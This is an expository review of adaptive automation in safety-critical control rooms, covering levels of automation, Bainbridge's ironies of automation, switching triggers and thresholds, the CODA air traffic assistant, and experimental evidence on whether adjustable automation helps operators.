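# Adaptive automation in safety-critical control rooms, and whether trust built in routine work carries over to emergencies

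## What does it mean for control-room automation to adapt?

In a control room, a small crew runs something too large for anyone to see directly, such as a nuclear power station, a chemical works, a sector of airspace or a railway. Automatic controllers and computers do much of the work, and the crew does the rest. In most control rooms, the designers fixed that division before operation began. Adjustable automation is automation whose share of the work can change during operation. It may carry out a task at one time, and at another only advise on it or leave it to the crew.

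The work of a nuclear crew shows why someone would want automation that adapts. At steady power, automatic controllers keep pressures, temperatures and water levels where they should be, while the operators watch, keep logs, test standby equipment and prepare systems for maintenance. In a disturbance, such as the failure of one of the pumps feeding water to the steam generators, alarms sound and the controllers compensate as far as they can. The operators open the matching procedure, perhaps lower the power, and try to find out why the pump stopped. If the water level keeps falling, the protection system automatically shuts the reactor down (a "scram"). The fuel still gives off heat after a scram, and if its cooling is in doubt, the crew has an emergency. They then work through emergency procedures, check that each automatic safety action took place, and diagnose the fault under time pressure.

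O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sort this work into generic tasks that recur in every state of the plant. Operators monitor the plant and detect problems, assess the situation, plan a response and carry it out. They also spend effort finding the right display. The balance among these tasks shifts between a quiet night, which is mostly monitoring, and an emergency. After an upset, more alarms can arrive at once than the crew can take in. This is one reason designers automated part of the monitoring, with software that filters out false and redundant alarms.

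### Levels, stages and degree of automation

Engineers call the machine's share of a task the level of automation. The idea goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. At the bottom of their ten-step scale, the human does everything. Further up, the computer offers options, then recommends one, then acts if the human approves, then acts unless the human objects in time. At the top, it acts alone and ignores the human. For nuclear plants, O'Hara and Higgins use a scale of five levels. A convenient example for illustrating these levels is a valve line-up, which means setting every valve along a pipe route open or shut before a pump starts.

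In manual operation, the operator reads the list, checks each valve and moves those that are out of place. In shared operation, the computer does part of the job, such as setting the motor-driven valves while the operator handles the others. In operation by consent, the computer moves each valve only after the operator approves, and the operator supervises it closely. In operation by exception, the computer works down the list unaided and stops only at points that the designers marked as critical, such as a valve that connects to a safety system. In autonomous operation, the operator watches and steps in as a backup where the design permits it.

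A single level of automation can't fully describe a line-up, though, because a line-up involves several kinds of work. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. In the line-up, these are reading the valve positions, noticing that a valve listed as open is shut, choosing which valve to move first, and moving it. Each stage can have its own level of automation. One plant might collect all the positions automatically and leave everything else to the crew, while another might automate only the movement of the valves, on the operator's orders.

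The degree of automation rises with both the level and how late in the sequence the machine does its work, so a fully automatic display of valve positions has a lower degree than a system that picks the valve and turns it.

Researchers dispute how well these scales describe real operators. In a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often don't match what observers see there. The scales are still useful for describing what a machine does, but less useful for predicting what its operators will do.

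### Why a fixed division of work disappointed

For decades, the standard way to divide work between people and machines was a Fitts list, named after the psychologist Paul Fitts, who set one out in a 1951 report on air traffic control. It lists what people do better and what machines do better. In a 1999 US Department of Defense version that O'Hara and Higgins reproduce, people are better at improvising, exercising judgement and reacting to unexpected, improbable events. Machines are better at fast responses, long computations and exact repetition. The designer works out which abilities a task needs and assigns it to people or machines accordingly.

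Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, called Fitts's original list well out of date, since sensors and computers now exceed people in many of the attributes that Fitts credited to humans. An updated list would still rest on the assumption that a machine can replace a person in one task without changing the person's other tasks. O'Hara and Higgins object that allocation changes the human role, and that some tasks need a person and a machine at once. They also concede that designers still use the lists widely.

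Some tasks can be done well enough by either a person or a machine. In a 1982 study for the NRC, Price plotted how well a machine could do each task against how well a person could. A designer should automate the tasks that only a machine does well, leave to people those that only people do well, and redesign those that neither can manage. The tasks that either could do fall in the middle of the plot. Pulliam and colleagues built an allocation method on this plot, but it assigned each of these tasks permanently to a person or a machine. O'Hara and Higgins point out that an allocation that changes may suit these tasks, though they found no method that designers could use to decide when to choose one.

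Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, raised a deeper objection in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge described designers who think the operator is unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. They automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary set of remaining tasks. These are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when something goes wrong, and Bainbridge argued that automation undermines the operator's ability to do either.

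Operators need practice to take over manual control well. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while novices made it oscillate around the target. Skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over. By then the process is probably misbehaving and needs more skill than usual to control. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people best recall what they use often.

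Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who must take over from an automatic controller in a hurry has no time to do so. Later researchers call this missing knowledge situation awareness, which means knowing the present state of the plant and the automation, and where both are heading.

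Operators also have trouble monitoring automation. Citing vigilance experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can replace this watch, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write a log does not help much either, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. If the designers installed the computer because it decides faster and on more variables than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control.

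Bainbridge's five-page paper reports no experiment. She argues from mechanism, so the strength of her argument depends on how much skill and awareness people actually lose, which later studies had to measure. Accident investigators have since encountered the same pattern. According to the official report on the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which killed 228 people, the crew probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed readings. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that continuous use of autopilots could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft by hand.

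According to *What to Automate* (2013), when automation reduces efficiency, performance or safety, the cause is typically that designers fixed its type and level permanently. O'Hara and Higgins also put much of the blame on displays, because many systems show too little of what the automation is doing for anyone to follow it. Bainbridge's explanation is lack of practice, so operators would become just as rusty with a machine that could change its level but rarely did. One remedy she proposed in *Ironies of Automation* was to give operators hands-on control for a short period in every shift, which is already a simple form of adjustable automation.

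### Adaptive and adaptable automation

In adaptable automation, the operator starts the change, for example by handing a valve line-up to the computer when the telephone rings. In adaptive automation, the system starts it after detecting a condition such as a plant event or signs that the operator has too much to do. The literature does not use these terms consistently. O'Hara and Higgins use "adaptive" for both and treat an operator's command as one more condition that can set off a change. Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, reviewed 14 empirical studies and found that they drew the distinction in different ways.

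Real systems can be both adaptable and adaptive. The Power Generation Control System of General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor has a manual mode, a semi-automatic mode that gives guidance but takes no control actions, and an automatic mode that carries them out. Operators choose among the modes, which makes the system adaptable. But when it detects a scram, a turbine trip or another abnormal condition, it switches to manual by itself, which also makes it adaptive. O'Hara and Higgins count this system as adaptive automation but exclude the plain manual/automatic switch found in older plants, because operators do not typically use that switch in response to their own workload. This distinction is hard to justify, since their account does not tie the choice of mode in the General Electric system to workload either.

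Workload here means how much of an operator's limited attention and effort the work takes up at a given time. It figures in the first of four benefits that O'Hara and Higgins list from earlier authors:

- Workload stays within bounds, neither overwhelming nor so light that the operator drifts off.
- Task performance improves, because the machine takes on more when manual performance falls short.
- Situation awareness improves, because the operator regularly has a part in the work.
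- Operators detect failures of the automation sooner and recover from them better, partly because they have kept up the skills to do so.

These are expectations, and they conflict. Relieving a busy operator means giving tasks to the machine, but operators maintain their awareness and skill by doing those tasks themselves. An adaptive system faces this trade-off each time it changes the level of automation, and the operator may be busiest just when understanding the plant matters most. Most of the evidence on whether such systems manage the trade-off comes from outside control rooms. Of the 14 studies that Saghafian and colleagues analysed, six concerned cars, five aerospace and one ships, while two had no stated sector.

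### Two things that can go wrong

The fourth benefit concerns failures of the automation. These are distinct from plant emergencies, which are dangerous disturbances in the plant or traffic under control. The automation can work properly or fail, both in an emergency and in normal operation, which gives four combinations.

| | Automation working | Automation failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Plant or traffic normal** | At an automated plant that Bainbridge knew of, operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. | Washington Metro, 2009: in the evening rush hour a faulty track circuit stopped detecting a train, and the control system let another run into it. |
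| **Plant or traffic in emergency** | Three Mile Island, 1979: emergency cooling pumps started automatically as the reactor lost water, and operators cut back their flow. | Air France 447, 2009: the autopilot disconnected after the airspeed sensors failed, and the crew lost control of the aircraft. |

At Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open. The operators misread a high water level in one vessel as a sign that the whole cooling system was too full, and overrode a safety system that was working as designed. Part of the core melted. A panel light had also led the operators to believe that the valve was shut, so the override can't be attributed to the misread water level alone.

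The Washington Metro failure occurred in ordinary traffic. The control system stopped detecting a train that had halted and kept sending speed commands to the one behind. Nine people aboard the second train died, including its operator. Air France 447 started in the same cell of the table, with failed automation during normal cruise, and moved into the emergency row as the crew struggled to take over. An automation failure can cause an emergency that the operator then has to manage without the automation.

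Some events are hard to place in the table. When Asiana Airlines flight 214 struck a seawall at San Francisco in 2013, its autothrottle was working as designed. It was in a "hold" mode, in which it did not control airspeed, but the pilots believed that it did. For them, this amounted to a failure they didn't know about.

Writers often use "abnormal operation" for all of these cases, so the phrase can refer to any cell except the top left. Bainbridge's abnormal conditions are mainly process upsets in which the operator must take over. O'Hara and Higgins use "degraded conditions" mostly when discussing faults in the automation. A result from one cell may not hold in another. The routine-failure trade-off, the claim that a higher degree of automation helps while it works and hurts more when it fails, compares the two columns. Whether operators' trust carries over from routine work to an emergency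 is a question about the rows.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, a person's belief that the automation will help achieve their goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the automation do the work or following its advice. An operator who doubts a controller may still rely on it because there is no time to do the job by hand. According to Lee and See, trust matters most when the automation is too complex, or the situation too unexpected, for anyone to understand the machine fully. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do in the situation at hand. Too much trust leads to misuse, which is relying on automation where it cannot cope, and too little leads to disuse, which is rejecting help that would have been sound. The night shift in the top-left cell looks like disuse, although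 Bainbridge interpreted it as pride in skill, since operators who stay in practice know that they can take over.

Nearly everything operators learn first-hand about the automation comes from that same top-left cell. A plant may run normally for years with its controllers working properly, and most crews encounter the other three cells only in simulator sessions and accident reports. The automation itself may also differ between routine operation and an emergency. In General Electric's reactor, the system that helps with every routine start-up hands control back to the crew at a scram, and the crew must then judge safety systems that it has rarely seen respond to a real event. This raises the question of whether trust earned in the top-left cell is a reliable guide to the other three.

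## What should make the automation change its level?

The rule that changes the automation's level partly determines whether the automation will be familiar to a crew in an emergency. The rule's designer must decide what can change, how many configurations to allow, how long each must last, and what triggers a change.

### What changes, and into how many configurations

Adaptive automation most obviously changes who does a task, as when the computer takes over a valve line-up from the operator. In a classification by Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), reported by O'Hara and Higgins, a system can also change the timing of tasks, the way it interacts with people, and the information it displays. For example, software could delay the reminder for a routine pump test until the crew has dealt with an alarm, or speak a warning that it would normally print. In a 2016 design by NuScale Power, a US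 developer of small reactors, the large overview screen rearranged itself after a disturbance to show relevant information. A badly chosen display change makes operators search for information but leaves every task with them, whereas a badly chosen change in who does a task can leave nobody looking after a valve.

Designers can define the configurations in advance or let operators compose them on the spot. Operators can train for predefined configurations, but these will fit the situation only roughly. Composing a configuration on the spot allows an exact fit but takes effort, and no training course can cover every combination. O'Hara and Higgins are also wary of having many configurations. They cite research in which operators monitored mode changes poorly, often did not know one had happened, and made more errors with systems that had many modes. They also expect rapid changes to confuse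 operators, but they do not specify a minimum time for a configuration to last.

### The triggers

Control-room work becomes more complex when more things need attention at once and when they affect one another, as when one fault sets off several alarms or several aircraft converge on one point. A trigger for changing the automation's level is useful if it detects the added complexity early enough for the automation to help. O'Hara and Higgins sort triggers into operator command, operator state, operator performance, plant state, events, and combinations of these.

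*Initiators and Triggering Conditions for Adaptive Automation in Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Le Blanc and Oxstrand, 2014), a review from Idaho National Laboratory, assessed a similar list of triggers for highly automated reactors still in design. Most of the experiments it covered found better performance with adjustable automation, whatever the trigger. Few compared triggers with one another, and many compared adjustable automation only with fully manual or fully automatic work. The evidence therefore gives little basis for ranking the triggers by results, and their practical strengths and weaknesses in a control room matter more.

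An operator who commands the change may know things that the automation does not, such as that a pump is about to return from maintenance. But the operator can respond to rising complexity only after noticing it. The command also takes effort when the operator is already busy, because they have to recognise the overload, choose a level and make the change. O'Hara and Higgins cite earlier work in which operators sometimes skipped such actions to save effort. Le Blanc and Oxstrand saw more promise in delegation interfaces, where the operator hands over a named task from a prepared list instead of choosing a general level. The supporting experiments mostly concerned unmanned vehicles, so the two reviewers wanted to see the idea tested on a complex process first.

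O'Hara and Higgins say that operators command the changes of level in all the nuclear systems they found, but this overlooks the automatic drop to manual in General Electric's reactor. One of the systems they found was FITNESS, a simulator prototype from the French utility Électricité de France that let operators choose how much of each procedure ran automatically. O'Hara and Higgins found no published evaluation of it.

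An operator-state trigger estimates workload, fatigue or engagement from signals such as heart rate or the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. It works continuously and needs no action from the operator, which suits people who mostly watch. It registers complexity only through its effect on the person, so an expert and a struggling novice facing the same alarms would get different amounts of help. This is useful, but the signal does not identify what is causing the strain or which task to take away. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), who designed a system that uses such signals, caution in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* that many other factors affect the signals and that some mental states affect the body only after a delay. Even when the reading is correct, the operator may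 not need help. Three former air traffic controllers told Marsman, Lingam and colleagues (2025), in *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*, that some stress makes them more efficient.

Le Blanc and Oxstrand found that EEG measures of engagement and delegation interfaces improved performance most consistently in the laboratory. They still advised against using EEG in reactor control rooms for now, because the equipment was intrusive and the analysis was laborious. Body signals also differ between people and from day to day, so the system would need careful calibration for each operator.

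An operator-performance trigger changes the level when someone works too slowly, makes errors or misses a step. It responds to a real decline in the work, but it detects complexity only after the operator has begun to fall behind. It also needs a steady supply of actions to score, which Le Blanc and Oxstrand thought unlikely in a highly automated reactor, where operators have few visible tasks. A missed response is easier to use as a trigger, since the system only has to detect that the procedure requires an action and that nobody has taken it. O'Hara and Higgins report Inagaki and Sheridan's suggestion that operators may accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

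IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, tried to make a performance trigger predictive. Their air traffic system looked for "self-complicating" decisions, in which a controller solves one conflict by creating others. A conflict means that two aircraft are on course to pass within five nautical miles of each other in the next five minutes. After each command, the system compared the change in the number of conflicts with the change expected from the best of four solutions it had computed. If the controller's choice added more conflicts than that solution, the system recorded a self-complicating decision. This measure can detect complexity before it adds to the controller's workload.

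A plant-state trigger uses measured quantities such as water level, reactor power or the number of aircraft in a sector. The sensors already exist, and a forecast of their values can trigger help before demand peaks. The trigger measures the plant's complexity directly, but only as far as the chosen quantities capture it. For example, twelve aircraft on parallel courses may be less work to manage than six on converging ones. The trigger also does not measure how tired the crew is, and it can go wrong if a sensor fails.

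An event trigger changes the automation's level when a definite event occurs, such as a scram. It is simple to build and easy for the crew to learn. Le Blanc and Oxstrand recommended it for faults that leave a person no time to respond, citing an experiment in which it improved performance during severe accidents. However, complexity can build for an hour without any single event setting off the trigger, and designers cannot write a trigger for an event they did not foresee. They can refine the triggers by modelling in advance how much work each scenario should cause, but the model will not show when a crew is having a harder time than predicted.

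Hybrid triggers combine several of these, so that one bad measurement matters less. A system that adds help when any one signal indicates overload will miss fewer overloads than one that requires all the signals to agree, but it will also make more needless changes of level. Hybrids are harder for operators to predict, because the same change can have several causes.

### The cost of switching

Each time the automation changes level, the operator has to notice the change, work out which tasks are now theirs, and pick up unfinished work where the machine left it. One experiment in Le Blanc and Oxstrand's review found that situation awareness dropped immediately after a shift. IJtsma and colleagues cite studies in which a tracking task alternated between person and machine at fixed intervals. More frequent switching improved performance but also raised workload ratings.

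The threshold for invoking the automation largely determines how often an operator faces this drawback. IJtsma and colleagues tested three thresholds with 18 students and staff of Delft University of Technology, none of them professional controllers, and analysed the results of 16. The system began to propose solutions after a participant had made one, two or three decisions that complicated their own task. At the lowest threshold, this help was active 24 per cent of the time, and participants had fewer conflict alerts than in the other conditions. They also created fewer conflicts themselves than at the highest threshold or with no help. However, overall workload ratings did not clearly change, and frustration scores were higher at the low and medium thresholds.

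The participants complained that the help interfered with their plans. Some had deliberately put aircraft on conflicting courses, intending to turn one of them later, and the system counted this as a poor decision. The researchers concluded that decision support is problematic unless a machine can better infer the person's intentions. They thought it might be more useful to help controllers integrate information and leave the decisions to them.

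A designer who adjusts an invoking threshold in small steps may see almost no effect until one step changes the operator's workload sharply. In *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling and Evaluation of Adaptive Automation*, Rusnock (2013) built a computer model of an operator who watches the outputs of several unmanned vehicles. Changing the threshold between 10 and 24 on the model's workload scale, or between 25 and 40, made almost no difference. Between 24 and 25, however, average workload in the busiest scenario jumped from 16.6 to 18.8, probably because the simulated workload itself moved in jumps as tasks began to overlap.

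### Why a single threshold oscillates

Suppose automation takes over a task when a workload score reaches 50 and returns it to the operator when the score drops below 50. If the score fluctuates between 49 and 51, the task will switch between them at every crossing. O'Hara and Higgins describe a performance score that drifts across its setpoint every few seconds, and they expect the problem to be worse with physiological measures, which can rise and fall quickly.

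The problem persists even in steady conditions, because the automation's help changes the workload score. When the automation takes over the task, the score falls below 50, so the automation returns the task and the score rises above 50 again.

The usual remedy is to set the two thresholds apart, a technique engineers call hysteresis. If the automation takes the task at 55 and returns it at 45, a score that varies between 49 and 51 won't trigger a switch. The gap has to be wider than both the score's normal variation and the drop that occurs when the automation takes the task. If that drop is 15 points, the score will fall from 55 to 40 and the automation will immediately return the task to the operator.

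A second safeguard is a minimum dwell time. It can require the score to stay beyond a threshold for some time before the level changes, which filters out brief spikes, or it can set how long a new level must last. IJtsma and colleagues used the second method, keeping the help active for 30 seconds, a duration they chose in preliminary tests. In Rusnock's simulation, longer holding times lowered both workload and situation awareness, with little further change beyond about 10 seconds. Fixed holding times reduced workload more than a separate threshold for switching off did, but the separate threshold preserved more situation awareness.

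These safeguards slow the system, so help arrives after the need has begun and stays after it has passed. The delay matters a great deal when a fault develops in ten seconds, though little when traffic builds up over ten minutes. Designers also cannot assume that the level will settle as the system runs. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu tracked the level of automation over time and found no strong evidence that it stabilised within 30 minutes.

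### CODA's switching rule

CODA, the Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant, is a European research project on en-route air traffic control, which handles aircraft between departure and arrival. Its switching rule is a hybrid that uses plant state, operator state, separate thresholds and dwell times together. Veyrié and colleagues define three modes:

- In Manual, CODA monitors and informs, and the controller keeps every task.
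- In Proactive-Light, CODA recommends taking over certain routine tasks and waits for the controller to approve.
- In Proactive-Strong, CODA starts to take over such tasks by itself, notifies the controller, and allows a short time for a veto.

They chose three modes because more would be harder to keep track of, and a manual/automatic switch could not distinguish between recommending an action and taking it.

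The mode depends on three indices. Traffic (T) reflects the number of aircraft, sector entries and exits, and converging flights. Task load (L) reflects pending routine tasks and the controller's recent interactions with the system. Mental state (M) is an estimate based on body signals and behaviour, and a higher value means a greater need for support. CODA rates each index as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), once for the present and once for the near future. The six ratings give 3⁶ = 729 possible states.

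For each index X, CODA combines the current rating X_c and the predicted rating X_p into a score:

S_X = w_c X_c + w_p X_p

The weights w_c and w_p add to 1, and a larger w_p makes the system respond more to the forecast. The overall score S is the highest of S_T, S_L and S_M. CODA moves up a mode when S stays at or above an upward threshold for a minimum time, and down a mode when S stays at or below a lower threshold for a time that is typically at least as long. A move to Proactive-Strong also requires a mental-state estimate with high enough confidence.

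Because 729 states are too many to review one by one, the team also trained a decision tree, a chain of yes/no questions about the six ratings that ends in "increase", "decrease" or "no change". They limited the tree to four questions in a row, which allows at most 16 rules for engineers and controllers to inspect. They also collected 215 judgements from project partners, students and expert controllers about what CODA should do in particular combinations of ratings, and used them to inspect and tune the policy.

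### A traffic build-up

Veyrié and colleagues want designers to fit the thresholds and times to each sector's practice. The numbers in this example are illustrative. The weights are w_c = 0.6 and w_p = 0.4. CODA enters Proactive-Light at 1.8 and leaves it for Manual at 1.4. It enters Proactive-Strong at 2.6 and drops back to Proactive-Light at 2.2. The score must stay past a threshold for one minute before CODA moves up a level, and for three minutes before it moves down. Each pair of ratings in the table lists the present rating first and the forecast second, and applies until the next row.

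| Minute | Traffic | Task load | Mental state | S_T | S_L | S_M | S | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Manual |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | Light from minute 3 |
| 6 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | Light |
| 9 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | Strong from minute 10 |
| 14 | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | Strong |
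| 17 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Light from minute 20 |
| 22 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Manual from minute 25 |

At minute 2 the sector is still quiet, and CODA begins to offer help only because the forecast raises the score to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the score would be only 1.4, and the offer would come at minute 7 instead of minute 3. The drawback of the earlier offer is that a wrong forecast can change the mode unnecessarily.

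The score is 2.4 at both minute 6 and minute 14, but the mode differs because the threshold for entering Proactive-Strong is above 2.4 and the threshold for leaving it is below 2.4. Separate thresholds cannot filter out every brief change, because the ratings move in whole steps. If current traffic alternates between high and medium while the forecast stays at medium, the score jumps between 2.6 and 2.0 and crosses both thresholds each time, so only the dwell times prevent repeated switching.

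Because the formula takes the highest score, three medium indices give the same result as one, 2.0, although a controller with moderate traffic, task load and fatigue is probably worse off than one with only moderate traffic. A high mental-state score alone could also move CODA to Proactive-Strong in an almost empty sector. Veyrié and colleagues elsewhere describe mental state as supporting such a move only when traffic or task load also indicates demand, but the formula does not include that condition. A drowsy controller on a quiet shift could therefore lose some of the little work there was. In the EEG experiments in Le Blanc and Oxstrand's review, however, performance was better when the system responded to low engagement by giving work back to the operator.

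### Losing the mental-state estimate at the peak

Suppose a sensor slips at minute 12 of the example and confidence in the mental-state estimate falls below the minimum. Traffic and task load are both still at 3.0, so the overall score does not change. CODA still leaves Proactive-Strong at once because, under the rule, it can't start taking over tasks without a reliable estimate. The sensor fault therefore deprives the controller of help when demand is highest.

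How far CODA drops when it loses the mental-state estimate is unclear. Veyrié and colleagues write that the system should then stay at Proactive-Light or in Manual, depending on the operating organisation's safety policy. Their transition rule, however, lists loss of the estimate as a reason to move from Proactive-Strong to Proactive-Light and from Proactive-Light to Manual. Applied literally, the rule would take the controller from the most help to none. The move from Manual back to Proactive-Light does not need the estimate, so after one minute at 3.0 CODA would move up again, then return to Manual because the estimate was still missing. The thresholds and dwell times should prevent this oscillation.

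If the policy lowers the automation only as far as Proactive-Light, the controller still has to approve each transfer during the busiest minutes. Keeping the current mode and warning the controller would avoid the sudden change, but CODA would then keep starting transfers without the safeguard its designers wanted. Marsman and colleagues drew up fourteen adaptation strategies for the project, which offer some protection against either outcome. One is that CODA should never take over so much that the controller could not safely take everything back if CODA failed.

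### What CODA never takes over

CODA is meant for routine support, such as changing an aircraft's transponder code, assigning a standard arrival route, passing on standard information or preparing a handover to the next sector. The controller always handles conflict detection and resolution, holding clearances, emergencies, changes of heading, level or speed that keep aircraft apart or manage a queue, and any other instruction closely tied to minimum separation. CODA also does not act on any flight in a detected or suspected conflict.

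Whether CODA may take on a task depends on the task's purpose and the situation. A speed change may qualify if it smooths the traffic flow, but not if it is meant to keep two aircraft apart. A transponder change is no longer eligible when it is part of an abnormal situation that needs the controller's immediate judgement. A controller could therefore rely on CODA for transponder changes every day but have to make them personally in an emergency.

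The design also depends on things that do not yet exist in operation. CODA's *Operational services and environment description (OSED)* (2024) assumes that employers may monitor controllers' mental states in real time and that reliable AI assistants will be available. Bonelli (2026), in *Human Machine Performance Envelope*, explains that CODA only proposes what to delegate and that the assistants that would do the work are outside the project. After a small real-time simulation, CODA (2025) rated the concept's technology readiness at level two of nine.

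### What controllers asked for

Veyrié and colleagues held three workshops in Toulouse in 2023 and 2024 with eight expert controllers (all instructors with more than 15 years' experience), three student controllers and two engineering students. The most specific requests came from the final workshop, which only two controllers attended, so the numbers are a starting point for testing.

Those two controllers rejected the prototype's five-second veto in Proactive-Strong and said ten seconds would be better, and fifteen better still. They also wanted to be able to take back any task that CODA had not yet started. They asked for a preview of mode changes five to six minutes ahead, because a change affects how they plan their traffic, and found three minutes uncomfortable. The switching rule alone does not provide this much notice. In the example, the score crosses the threshold for Proactive-Strong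 only one minute before the mode changes, so CODA would have to forecast its score several minutes further ahead.

The controllers thought a plain fatigue warning would be enough, with details available on request and perhaps an alert to the supervisor. They did not want a continuous display of their mental state. They wanted CODA's actions marked on the radar screen and its task codes made clear, but did not want to lose time checking its work. They also recommended moderate use, so that controllers would keep their skills.

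Controllers suggested demonstrating CODA in five to ten minutes of heavy traffic to earn their trust. Veyrié and colleagues took this to mean tests at medium or high workload, but not in emergencies. Such a demonstration would show controllers how CODA behaves when they are busy, but not in an emergency.

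## Does adjusting the level of automation help, and who should control it?

Thresholds, dwell times and the drawbacks of switching are worth accepting only if people work better with adjustable automation than with a fixed level of automation. Many researchers report this benefit, but several of their experiments could not have shown it because they compared adjustable automation only with manual work.

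### What a fair test needs

Wilson and Russell (2007) asked people to control four simulated unmanned aircraft and pick out targets to bomb. When signals from the brain, heart and eyes indicated high workload, the system slowed the targets down and made status messages quicker to reach. Performance was 50 per cent better than in unaided work. But O'Hara and Higgins point out that the study compared this aid only with manual work. Most people would do better on slower targets, whether or not the system slowed them at the right moments.

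A fairer test includes a group with fixed automation, which gives the same help as the adaptive system but gives it all the time. In a driving-simulator study by Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2012), the help differed. The adaptive system warned drivers who were drifting out of position in their lane, while the fixed system only showed their position on a display. Drivers kept to the lane better with the adaptive system, but perhaps only because a warning attracts more attention than a display.

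Even when the help is the same, adaptive automation may produce better results either because the help came when people needed it or because people benefited from alternating between manual and automatic work, regardless of timing. To separate these explanations, researchers can add a yoked group, in which each participant is paired with someone in the adaptive group and gets every change of level at the same moment as that partner. Both partners then get the same number and length of changes, but the timing does not depend on the yoked participant's own need.

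| Comparison group | What a better result with adjustable automation would show |
|---|---|
| Manual work only | Some help is better than none. |
| Fixed automation giving the same help throughout | Changing the level is better than leaving it alone. |
| Yoked group | Help timed to a person's need is better than the same help at unrelated times. |

### Comparisons with fixed automation

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009) had university students supervise several unmanned air and ground vehicles on a simulated reconnaissance mission. Among other tasks, the students pressed the space bar whenever a target they had already identified moved on the map. They worked without automation, with automatic target recognition as a fixed aid, or with target recognition that came on when they were missing too many of these movements. They detected movements best and rated their workload lowest with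 the adaptive version, and they detected movements worst without automation. Both kinds of automation improved their situation awareness, but the adaptive kind improved it no more than the fixed kind.

Calhoun, Ward and Ruff (2011) used a similar trigger for people who monitored several unmanned aircraft and analysed the images they sent back. The system combined performance on several tasks into one score, adding automation when the score was low and removing it when it was high. Participants analysed images better than with fixed automation, and they rated their workload lower and their situation awareness higher. They also tended to do better on the other main tasks, though not always significantly. In a follow-up by Calhoun and colleagues (2012), participants were again faster and more accurate with adaptive automation, but the differences in rated workload and situation awareness were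 not significant.

Other comparisons gave weaker or opposite results. De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) provided automation only when students had many vehicles to control. The students detected targets no better than with fixed automation, although their workload and situation awareness scores improved. Cosenzo and colleagues (2010) changed the level of automation with the number of targets on the screen. When the number rose, students' threat detection suffered less than with fixed automation, but no less than in manual work. In a follow-up by Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011), more automation helped at every task load, but switching between levels made performance worse when the load was high. The researchers thought the changes distracted people who were already very busy, which is when an adaptive system is most likely to make a change.

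O'Hara and Higgins summarise all these experiments but do not give the number of participants or the size of the differences. The results therefore support a benefit over fixed automation in some tasks, but its size can't be estimated. All the experiments used simulated unmanned vehicles, and none of these comparisons included a yoked group.

### Does the timing of the help matter?

Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, did use a yoked group. Their 36 students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross while counting high-pitched tones among low ones. For 12 of the students, brain activity decided who did the tracking. The system computed an engagement index from the power of the EEG signal in three frequency bands:

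engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

Theta covers 4 to 8 cycles per second, alpha 8 to 13 and beta 13 to 22. A higher index means the person is more engaged. Every two seconds, the system averaged the index over the previous 20 seconds and compared it with the student's own resting baseline. The machine took over the tracking when the average was above the baseline and gave it back to the student when the average was below. In a separate trial, the researchers reversed this rule, so the system pushed engagement further from the baseline.

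Another 12 students were yoked to the first 12, and the last 12 had the same number of changes at random times. Average tracking error was 8.6 in the adaptive group, 11.1 in the yoked group and 10.5 in the random group. The difference between groups only just reached statistical significance, and it came from the trial with the intended rule. Workload ratings on a 100-point scale differed more, at 64, 88 and 89. (O'Hara and Higgins appear to describe the same experiment, but credit it to Sebok and colleagues.)

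This is good evidence that timing can matter, at least for a simple task. Under the intended rule, however, control of the tracking task switched about 69 times in 16 minutes, or about once every 14 seconds. A crew could not hand over a valve line-up or a sector of airspace that often.

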